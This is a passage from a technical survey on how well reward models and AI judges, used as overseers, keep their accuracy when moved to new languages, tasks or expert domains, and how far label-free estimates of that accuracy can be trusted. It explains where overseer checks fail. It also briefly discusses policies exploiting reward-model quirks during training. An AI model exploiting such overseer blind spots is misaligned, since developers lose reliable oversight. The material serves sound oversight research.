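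The company could instead measure expansion from English to languages in which it has expert labels, and assume a similar value for Kazakh. The bound would then be a forecast that could turn out wrong. It would depend on Kazakh resembling those languages, and the impossibility theorems imply that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

### Neighbours for expert and long answers

Paraphrasing suits film reviews because the verdict rarely depends on one detail. In an answer about medicines, changing 5 mg to 50 mg adds only one character but can make a safe answer dangerous, and a fluent paraphrase might drop the exception for patients with kidney disease. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which expert answers are neighbours. It would be better to keep the facts that the comparison depends on and change everything else, for example by translating both responses, reordering independent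 points or substituting a drug with the same interaction.

An expert can sometimes confirm such a link without knowing which response is better. A mathematician can see that renaming the variables in two long proofs doesn't change which one is better, even if checking either proof would take a week. Verifying a link therefore takes less work than verifying a label, at least for changes this simple.

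Safe changes of this kind may not connect the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones. No paraphrase turns a recipe question into one about drug interactions, so a reward model trained on consumer questions could be perfectly robust to rewording while the pharmacists' questions still had no labelled neighbours. Broader neighbourhoods would connect more cases, perhaps through consumer questions about common painkillers, but they would also join more cases whose correct labels differ. An accurate reward model should then label some neighbours differently, which would count as a lack of robustness in the bound. The problem is worse for long answers, because a report can be right in twenty places and wrong in one, and correcting that one passage changes the label.

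## Estimating an overseer's accuracy without target labels

Several procedures produce a label-free estimate, which is a forecast of a predictor's accuracy in the target domain made from unlabelled target data. The evidence for them is mainly experimental. Different labellings can fit the same data, so each procedure must assume a link between what a developer can observe in the target domain and how often the predictor is wrong there. The experiments described here used ordinary classifiers, mostly image classifiers, rather than reward models. A developer could apply the same steps to a reward model that judges pairs, and small examples show where those steps would fail.

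### Counting the close calls

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's scores for two responses into the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, which serves as the model's confidence. A reward model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Developers can adjust a network until it is calibrated in the source domain, but it often loses that calibration in a new one. Garg and colleagues calibrated image classifiers in the source domain and used their average confidence to estimate their accuracy on natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimates were off by 6 percentage points on average.

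Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to sort examples. The developer takes labelled source examples held out from training and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. The estimated target error is the share of target examples below that threshold. The examples below it need not be the misjudged ones, as long as their share changes with the error rate.

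A reward model's confidence on a pair is the size of the difference between the two scores. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 1 point to the longer response. In the source domain, the better response is the shorter one in 40% of pairs, and its quality advantage is spread evenly from 0 to 4 points. The reward model is wrong when the better response is shorter and less than 1 point better, which happens in 10% of pairs. The scores differ by less than 0.5 when the better response is shorter and between 0.5 and 1.5 points better, which is also 10% of pairs, so the threshold is 0.5.

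| Domain | Better response is shorter | Difference in quality | True error | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40% | 0 to 4 points | 10% | 10% |
| Target with more short winners | 80% | 0 to 4 points | 20% | 20% |
| Target with subtler differences | 40% | 0 to 1 point | 40% | 20% |

ATC's estimate remains correct when short responses win more often. Garg and colleagues prove this for a similar artificial task, in which a misleading feature becomes more or less closely linked to the label. But when the quality differences shrink, the length bonus outweighs them in every pair where the shorter response is better, and in half of those pairs by more than 0.5 points. ATC then misses half the errors. Expert answers could easily cause this problem, because two long answers about a drug may differ only in one dose.

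In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC's average error was 0.8 points on the variations of ImageNet and 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, but 7.1 points on online comments labelled as toxic or not, the only task with two labels. Estimates were also worse when the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes. On one image dataset of living things, the average error was 4.2 points for subtypes the classifier had seen in training and 11.4 points for new ones. Expert questions are arguably a new subtype of the questions that consumers ask.

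ATC cannot detect when a reward model is confidently wrong. On Clymer and colleagues' length datasets, a reward model that had learned to prefer short responses could have equally large score differences in both domains. ATC would then estimate near 100% accuracy in the target domain, where the true accuracy would be 0%.

### Agreement between several models

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. Earlier work had found that when each network trained on a task is plotted by its source accuracy and target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line is straightest on the probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a normal curve and so stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. Finding this line requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that agreement, the share of examples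 on which two networks make the same prediction, can be measured without labels, and that plotting target agreement against source agreement usually gives almost the same line.

A developer can therefore measure how often each pair of networks agrees in the source and in the target, fit a line to those points, and use it to convert a network's source accuracy into a target accuracy. For small photographs with artificial snow added, the fitted line was

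target = 0.766 × source − 0.266,

with both values on the probit scale. A source accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on that scale, which the line converts to 0.72, or 76%. The line through the true accuracies gives 75%.

A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others in the target domain. On eight shifts where the agreement points formed a tight line, its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. On two others, photographs from wildlife cameras and images of cancer tissue, the points were scattered and the error was about 5 points, compared with 12 for ATC. A developer can see the scatter without labels and distrust the estimate, which is an advantage over ATC.

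Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch, whereas developers usually build reward models by briefly fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Copies of one pretrained model may be so similar that they make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make such copies differ: varying the order of the training data, the subset of data used, or the random starting weights of the final layer. Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often in the target as in the source, which wrongly suggested that accuracy had hardly fallen. On corrupted photographs, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and by 36% to 37% with the other methods.

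Using several pretrained models with randomly initialized final layers gave good estimates on language tasks. For question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the estimates were off by 0.6% to 6.3% of the true value, compared with 4% to 24% for ATC. A reward model's score also comes from a final layer, so a company could cheaply train a dozen copies with different starting weights in that layer. The method is less suitable for a language model that judges responses from a prompt alone, because agreement between models did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

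### Errors that overseers share

Agreement can reveal only the errors that models do not have in common. When two reward models are both wrong about a pair, they pick the same response, because there is only one wrong answer. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate e and both are wrong on a share s of pairs, then

disagreement = 2(e − s), so e = ½ disagreement + s.

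The developer can measure the disagreement in the target but not s.

| Domain | Each model's error | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Target A | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Target B | 40% | 30% | 20% |

In both targets, agreement falls from 90% to 80%. Since the source accuracy is also 90%, a line through that point gives an estimated accuracy of 80% in both. This estimate is correct for target A and 20 points too high for target B. The method works only if shared and separate errors grow together in the right proportion. They apparently did so in many image datasets, but nobody has a general explanation for this.

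Reward models can easily share errors. If the company trains ten copies on the same consumer comparisons, and consumers prefer reassuring answers, all ten will probably prefer reassuring answers to pharmacists' questions too. Random final layers cannot remove a preference that comes from the labels. Training on comparisons from different groups of annotators might help, but only where the groups make different mistakes.

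### Searching for a rival standard

Instead of estimating the error, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give an upper bound on it. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original one in the source and disagree with it in the target as much as possible. The critic represents a rival account of what the correct labels could be. If it disagrees with the original on a share D_S of source examples and D_T of target examples, the bound is

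ε_T ≤ ε_S + (D_T − D_S) + a term for sampling error.

In the earlier example, the English comparisons fit completeness and readability equally well, and the reward model follows readability on the 30% of Kazakh pairs where the two standards conflict. A critic that judged by completeness would disagree with the reward model 30 percentage points more often in Kazakh than in English. With a source error of 10%, the bound would be 40%, which is the reward model's true error if completeness is the right standard. With 5,000 examples from each domain and 99% confidence, the sampling term adds about 5 percentage points to the bound.

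The classical divergence also measures disagreement, but between any two predictors in the model class. Rosenfeld and Garg instead compare the classifier being evaluated with a simple critic, which is a linear function of the classifier's internal features or its final outputs. The bound holds if the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a developer cannot confirm it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by arguing that the true labels are not chosen to make the classifier fail, and that simple functions of a network's features often remain accurate in new domains.

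The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the bound under ordinary and domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | True error within prediction, ordinary training | True error within prediction, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
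| Critic using final outputs | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

An estimate without systematic bias would be too low about half the time. ATC's was too low for 70% of the shifts, and its overestimates of accuracy grew as true accuracy fell, so ATC was least reliable where a developer most needs a warning. The critic avoids this but gives a looser bound. The critic's failures after domain-adversarial training were predictable, because that training removes the differences between domains that a critic uses. The same caution probably applies to reward models trained with DIAL.

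For reward models, the choice between outputs and features matters even more. The output for a pair is essentially one number, the score difference. A critic given only this number can do little more than shift the threshold at which the first response wins, so it could not represent a change from readability to completeness. The company would need a critic that uses all the features, and that kind of critic gave the looser bound on images.

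Such a critic might still give a useful bound for Kazakh. If it scores each response with a linear function, a feature that only identifies the language has the same value for both responses and cancels out when their scores are compared. The critic therefore cannot reverse all its choices in Kazakh by using such a feature, as the predictors in the classical bound can. To do so, it would need features whose relationship to response quality differs between the two languages.

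The way the critic is trained can also make the bound too low. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so developers train the critic on a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two labels, minimising the usual losses can fail to maximise the gap in disagreement, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Their replacement loss found the largest gap in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But with either loss, when they set a high confidence level, the bound failed more often than that level allows.

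With two labels, the usual losses are equivalent to the new one and do not have this flaw, so the proof matters for an overseer that grades responses from 1 to 5 but not for one that picks the better of two. A critic for pairwise judgements can still miss the largest gap if it has too little data or too few features.

### Ranking domains

A company deciding where to send its few annotators only needs to know in which domains its overseer is likely to be least accurate. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested whether domains can be ranked this way, using offensive language in tweets from 15 American cities and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories. They trained or prompted a classifier with examples from one domain, then trained or prompted a second model to predict which examples the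 classifier would get wrong. They counted the predicted errors in every other domain to estimate the classifier's accuracy there, and ranked the domains by these estimates. The table shows the rank correlations between estimated and true accuracies, averaged over the choice of source domain.

| Error predictor | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
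| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa, a smaller language model | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Linear model using word pairs | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of label meanings, with no error predictor | 0.04 | 0.30 |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a ranking with a correlation of 0.64 puts about 73% of pairs of domains in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.39 puts about 63% in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. A correlation of 0.64 would make the ranking useful for deciding which domains to annotate, but following it would often mean choosing the wrong domain.

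Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews to the narrow range of true accuracies. The standard deviation was 1.5 points across product categories and 2.8 points across cities, so small errors in the estimates could easily change the order of the categories. When they widened the differences between domains by adding mistakes, the correlations rose, and the rise was steadier if the mistakes fell on examples that the error predictor had flagged. Some of the disagreement also comes from noise in the true accuracies. The cities average roughly 950 tweets each, so a measured accuracy near 81% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

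Choosing an error predictor is harder. Gemma gave the best ranking of cities but a useless ranking of product categories, and a company without target labels would not have known which result to expect. It may be easier to compare a high-resource language with one the model barely knows, because the true difference is probably much larger than 3 points.

### What a few target labels add

Even 50 labelled pairs from the pharmacists can show that an estimate is badly wrong. Suppose ATC predicts an accuracy of 88%, but the reward model is right on only 35 of the 50 pairs. A reward model with 88% accuracy would score that low in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples, so the company should discard the prediction.

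Labels can also correct what an overseer reports. Suppose the overseer passes or fails single responses, and the company wants to know what share of its assistant's responses are acceptable to pharmacists. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable responses that the overseer passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. If a share θ of responses are acceptable, the overseer passes a share

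p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening tests in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language models that act as judges, and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the two rates. The correction remains valid when θ differs between domains, as long as the overseer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

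Suppose the company measures a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in English and uses these rates to correct the results in Kazakh, where half of the responses are acceptable. The table compares a case where the rates are the same in Kazakh with one where the overseer becomes lenient because it cannot detect pharmacological errors in that language.

| Overseer in Kazakh | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share it passes | After correction with English rates | Truly acceptable |
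|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as in English | 90% | 80% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 75% | 50% |

For the lenient overseer, the correction makes the estimate slightly worse. It would also lead the company to overestimate the overseer's accuracy, calculating 87.5% from the English rates and the corrected share when the true figure is 72.5%.

The two rates can change even if the overseer treats each response as before. Sensitivity is an average over all acceptable responses, so if the overseer passes 95% of short acceptable answers and 60% of long ones, its sensitivity falls when answers get longer. Lee and colleagues suggest extending the method to account for such factors, but the company would first have to know which factors matter.

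Prediction-powered inference, another way to combine an overseer with human labels, corrects the average instead. It takes the share of target responses that the overseer passes and adds the average difference between human labels and the overseer's verdicts in a labelled sample. If that sample comes from another domain, the method assumes that the average difference is the same in both. Suppose 80% of the English responses are acceptable. With the rates in the table, the overseer passes 76% of all English responses, so the correction adds 4 points. In Kazakh, even with unchanged rates, adding 4 points would raise the estimate from 55% to 59%, further from the true 50%.

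If the labelled sample comes from the target, the method is unbiased however much the overseer has changed. But the overseer may then contribute little. Suppose pharmacists label 200 randomly chosen Kazakh responses, the company has unlimited unlabelled ones, and the overseer is the lenient one from the table. The approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Method using 200 Kazakh labels | Margin of error |
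|---|---|
| Count the acceptable responses and ignore the overseer | ±6.9 points |
| Estimate sensitivity and specificity, then correct | ±11.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±6.0 points |

The last method, PPI++, gives less weight to the overseer's verdicts when they are less informative. In this example, it helps about as much as increasing the number of labels from 200 to 268. The correction by sensitivity and specificity is worse than ignoring the overseer.

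Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven language models they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to meet this condition, even in the most favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. An overseer that is accurate in the target domain can therefore make the estimate from a given set of human labels more precise, but developers have the least reason to worry about such overseers.

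### Reusing labels for another model

Developers often compare several assistants with one overseer. Each assistant's responses are a different domain for the overseer, even if the questions stay the same, so the overseer's sensitivity and specificity may differ between assistants. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring them once and using them for every assistant can lead to serious errors.

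Fiedler summarises an overseer's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch between the borrowed rates and the true ones by 1/J. If J is 0.1, a mismatch of 1 percentage point in the share of passes changes the estimate by 10 points. PPI++ avoids this amplification when each assistant has its own labelled sample. Adapting PPI++ so that assistants share one sample turns it into the same correction, which amplifies mismatches in the same way.

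In one test, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and two other language models judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
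| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI++ with separate samples | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |

The shared correction made the error much larger, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer would have appeared statistically significant. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

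Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have caught the problem in biology. In mathematics, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen when the two were practically tied. Measuring J separately also requires labels for each model, which brings back much of the labeling that sharing a correction was meant to avoid.

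## Evidence from transfer between languages

Most written languages are easy to tell apart, so almost all pairs have the maximum divergence. The classical bound is therefore vacuous for nearly every pair, and it cannot rank the pairs by expected transfer. In experiments, transfer has ranged from nearly complete to none.

### Training a model with a foreign reward model

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve models that write in another. One task was to summarise documents in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese, and people had rated summaries in each language as good or bad. The other was open-ended conversation in English, Spanish or Russian.

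They started with a model fine-tuned on examples of the task and used the reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, this fine-tuned model generates 64 outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A judge compared the results with outputs from the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows win rates for best-of-n summaries, with Google's PaLM-2-L as the judge.

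| Language of the summaries | Native reward model | English reward model | Average of five foreign reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 51.2% |
| English | 55.5% | – | 49.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 62.2% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 59.3% |

The English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, and again when GPT-4 was the judge. Of the 30 pairings of a reward model with a foreign language, 26 had win rates above 50% and 17 beat the native reward model.

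Human judges of English and Spanish summaries preferred those produced after reinforcement learning 59% to 66% of the time, regardless of the reward model's language. Foreign reward models had higher win rates than the native one in eight of ten pairings, but the differences were under 5 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. In conversation, the English reward model barely helped in Spanish, with a win rate of 52%, compared with 56% for the Spanish one. The human results are good evidence that transfer works, but they do little to show that a foreign reward model is better than a native one.

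### Why a foreign reward model might do better

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns quirks from its training data, such as scoring particular words highly. A model writing in the same language can raise its score by using those words, but a model writing in another language rarely produces them. As evidence, they found that word counts explained slightly more of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language than in foreign ones (65% against 63%). They also trained new reward models on data translated into the target language. These had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for direct transfer, though translation errors could explain the difference.

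If quirks were the main reason, native reward models should generally do worse than foreign ones. This can be checked by averaging the published win rates, because every reward model and every language appears equally often among the 36 pairings. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, native pairings average 58.7% and foreign ones 58.8%. With GPT-4, the averages are 58.6% and 58.4% for best-of-n, and 59.0% and 58.4% after reinforcement learning, where exploitation should be worst. Native reward models may understand the text better, which could offset the harm from quirks. A simpler explanation is that some reward models are better than others in every language. The English one was trained on 14,031 ratings, and the others on between 7,679 and 8,741.

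A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its usefulness. The English reward model was right on 62% of German ratings and the German one on 71%, yet the English one selected better German summaries. When Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by accuracy and by win rate, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.1. They also could not predict win rates from the amount of pretraining text, grammatical features, or how far training had moved the policy. A developer who could forecast accuracy perfectly would therefore still not have known which reward model to use. Past results were more helpful, since a reward model that worked well for some target languages usually worked well for others, especially with best-of-n sampling.

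### The drop from English

To measure accuracy in more languages, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated an English benchmark, RewardBench, into 22 languages. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check and filter the output, although Zhou and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, describe its translations as professional human work. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 points for language models prompted to act as judges and by more than 8 points for reward models trained as classifiers. Among the ten best overseers, the drop averaged about 2 points on reasoning and 6 on chat and safety.

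Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made their own translations of RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy of four overseers in English and how many percentage points it changes in each other language. The first two are trained reward models, and the last two are language models that write out a judgement.

| Overseer | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
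|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | −10.3 | −11.5 | −18.9 | −20.8 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 89.4% | −10.5 | −9.9 | −14.9 | −16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | −6.3 | −8.1 | −11.5 | −14.6 |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | 90.0% | −6.9 | −8.5 | −14.4 | −15.9 |

All four did worst in Chinese, which is surprising for a language with so much training text. GPT-4o scored 79.8% in Chinese on Gureja and colleagues' translations, nearly 8 points higher than in this test. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o or different scoring, but part of the gap probably comes from the translation. Gureja and colleagues found that switching to a better translation system raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

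The languages that are difficult also vary between reward models. On M-RewardBench, a reward model built on Llama averaged 76% but scored only 64% in Hebrew. One built on Qwen scored 70% in Hebrew, about its average, but only 61% in Greek and Hindi. A forecast based only on the language would miss these differences, so the developer has to measure something in the particular model.

Newer overseers do better than older ones in widely used languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracies above 90% for three overseers on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench. *CroCo* (2026) also found that two recent overseers, one with only 8 billion parameters, beat the benchmark's original baselines.

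Reward models can do much worse in low-resource languages. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three preference datasets into the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and checked the translations by hand. Across all combinations of language and dataset, two reward models averaged 53%, barely better than guessing. One of them, which did well on Zhou and colleagues' safety questions in both English and Ukrainian, was right only 44% of the time on a different set of safety comparisons in Santali. The model probably can't read Santali well enough. A difference in cultural standards is not the obvious explanation, because the correct labels came from the English originals.

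### Sentence alignment as a forecast

A developer would want to know about a failure like the one in Santali before relying on the reward model. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) proposed a measurement that requires translated sentences but no preference labels in the target language. They trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using 24,576 English prompts that each had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models in 17 languages with prompts designed to elicit toxic text.

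Training in English alone substantially reduced toxicity across languages. The average chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues traced the transfer in mGPT to 36 neurons that each promote toxic words in several languages. English training made these neurons less active in every language, and manually suppressing them also reduced toxicity.

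If the languages share these neurons, transfer should be best where the model represents a sentence much as it represents the English translation. Li and colleagues estimated this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts available in all the languages and matched each non-English prompt to the English prompt with the most similar internal representation. Retrieval accuracy is how often the match was the correct translation, averaged over the model's layers.

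The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for two sizes of BLOOM, and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the language with the higher retrieval accuracy would also have the larger reduction in toxicity in 70% to 79% of pairs.

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval can predict transfer, but they did not fit the relationship on some languages and test it on others. With 17 languages, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The languages also aren't independent. Romance and Germanic languages have both high retrieval accuracy and large reductions in toxicity, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between them and the rest. The amount of pretraining text might also predict transfer, since the four languages with the smallest reductions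 in mGPT (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) had the least text.

The agreement across four models is encouraging, but all four results depend on the same English training data and the same automatic toxicity classifier, which may be less accurate in some languages. Retrieval therefore looks more promising for ranking languages than for making numerical forecasts. It also remains to be shown that retrieval can rank languages by reward model accuracy, a different outcome from policy toxicity.

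### Why distance is the wrong measure

Retrieval can succeed where the divergence is at its maximum. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, one for its language and one for its content:

| Text | English version | Kazakh version |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| C | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |

A domain classifier can use the first number to tell the two languages apart without error, so the divergence is 2. But the nearest English text to each Kazakh text is still its translation, so retrieval accuracy is 100%. A reward model that uses only the second number would transfer perfectly.

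If the reward model also gave some weight to the first number, every Kazakh score would shift by the same amount and pairwise accuracy would not change. Real reward models behave somewhat like this. Zhou and colleagues found that the same content scored higher in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

Measuring distance between internal representations instead of raw texts is therefore not enough of an improvement. It can also mislead, because a model whose representations are more similar across languages can be less accurate. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons in five languages and measured how similarly each model represented a given text across those languages. Training on English changed the representations least, and training on Korean made them most alike. Yet the English reward model was more accurate in Korean than the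 Korean one. Hong and colleagues argue that training in other languages collapsed useful distinctions that the base model had learned. Zhao and colleagues' theory of matched features allows for this kind of damage, although five languages and two base models are little evidence for a general rule. DIAL, by contrast, raised accuracy while making representations more similar across languages.

Retrieval is less vulnerable to a collapse because a translation has to be closer to the original than any other text is. In this respect it resembles the links between neighbouring cases in the expansion theory. But matching translations doesn't guarantee that good and bad responses stay separate. When Ghosal and colleagues plotted the reward model's representations of Santali responses, the safe and unsafe ones overlapped. Adding labelled examples from related languages to the prompt separated them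 and raised accuracy on one safety dataset from 44% to 68%.

A developer with a good translator can test the reward model more directly by translating a few hundred labelled English comparisons and counting its mistakes. Retrieval is still useful for screening many languages with little effort, because it can use any existing parallel text. Neither test can show whether people who speak the language would choose the same response.

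### Translated labels and native judgements

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample of their translated comparisons. Before the translations were filtered and refined, the annotators agreed with the English labels on 84% of the Hindi comparisons, 87% of the Indonesian ones and 80% of the Spanish ones. Afterwards, they agreed on 94% to 98%. Most of the disagreements concerned safety questions on which an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. This approach makes sense for a benchmark with a fixed definition of safety, but it can remove differences in standards that a developer needs to know about. However, the original disagreements aren't clear evidence of cultural differences, since English speakers might also have disagreed with the labels.

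Translated labels can also make English training data look better than native data. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, English reward models beat those trained in the target language in all four languages, by an average of 3 to 6 points. But the target-language models were trained on machine translations of the same English comparisons, so their training data had the same preferences in worse text. Wu and colleagues used ratings from people who judged summaries in each language. On those ratings, the native reward model was more accurate than the English one in four of the five non-English languages, with average accuracies of 71% and 67%. The documents also differed between languages, so different standards for judging summaries explain at most part of this gap.

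Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a benchmark of questions specific to ten cultures. For each question, a language model wrote a good response using relevant cultural reference material, and other models wrote bad responses from mismatched material. The overseer must pick the good response out of four. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies and tested the policies on cultural tasks. Accuracy on the translated M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%. One overseer, RRM-7B, scored 80% on M-RewardBench and 41% on CARB, while another, JudgeLRM-7B, scored 69% and 57%.

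A benchmark about culture should predict performance on cultural tasks better than a general one, so these results don't make M-RewardBench useless for other purposes. CARB also tests knowledge more than preference. A response that misdescribes a Korean custom is wrong whoever reads it, and Zhang and colleagues based their labels on reference material, with human checks on a sample, rather than on native speakers' preferences.

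Data on native preferences are becoming easier to find. *CARE* (2025) lists the Chinese and Japanese comparisons in HelpSteer3 as natively collected, unlike the translated versions of other datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. Testing one reward model on both translated and native comparisons about the same subjects would give a rough estimate of how much the translated labels miss. In the case of the Kazakh pharmacists, the company could reject a reward model that scored near 50% on translated comparisons, but even if the model scored 90%, the company would still have to ask some pharmacists which responses they prefer.

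## Evidence from transfer between tasks and levels of difficulty

A reward model that fails on an accurately translated comparison is most likely weak in that language. When the task changes, it can also fail on text it interprets perfectly, because it learned the wrong criterion from the source labels.

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure with 69 pairs of source and target datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA reward models on about 650 comparisons from each source. In six of the eight categories of pairs, the target looks very different from the source because, for example, the subject changes, the problems get harder, or the text switches to Spanish. The other two categories are designed to show which criterion a reward model has learned.

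The reward models coped with many of the large surface changes. After training on ordinary Python problems, LLaMA-30B did 96% as well on problems in an altered version of Python as it did when trained on the altered version itself. It did much worse on the probes:

| Trained on | Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the probe's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
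| Python problems | Science questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying them | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |

The last column suggests that LLaMA-30B could recognise the better responses. The source labels didn't distinguish the right criterion from the wrong one, since a correct Python program is both a helpful response and a typical piece of internet text. Not every probe revealed a failure. For example, the reward model trained on puzzles scored 94% on one that tests for pandering to the user.

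Before any fine-tuning, a language model can choose between two responses by picking the one with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words it gives a higher probability on average. Clymer and colleagues found that the fine-tuned reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of target pairs and with the true labels on only 66%. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's accuracy. A developer might therefore expect more errors where the correct response is unusual text, but this pattern depends on the training data. The correlation disappeared when the rule did worse than chance on the source.

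A smaller model's accuracy was a better predictor of a larger model's. LLaMA-13B's accuracies across the shifts correlated at 0.95 with LLaMA-30B's, and those of a model with 3 billion parameters still correlated at 0.74. A developer could save money by testing many training methods on a small model, but measuring even the small model's accuracy requires labels from the target domain.

### The 15 hardest shifts

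Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the 69 shifts as a benchmark, looking for variety and for cases where ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. They compared seven ways of adapting LLaMA-30B. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which computes the model's average internal activations for good responses and for bad ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. For a new pair, it picks the response that lies further along that direction.

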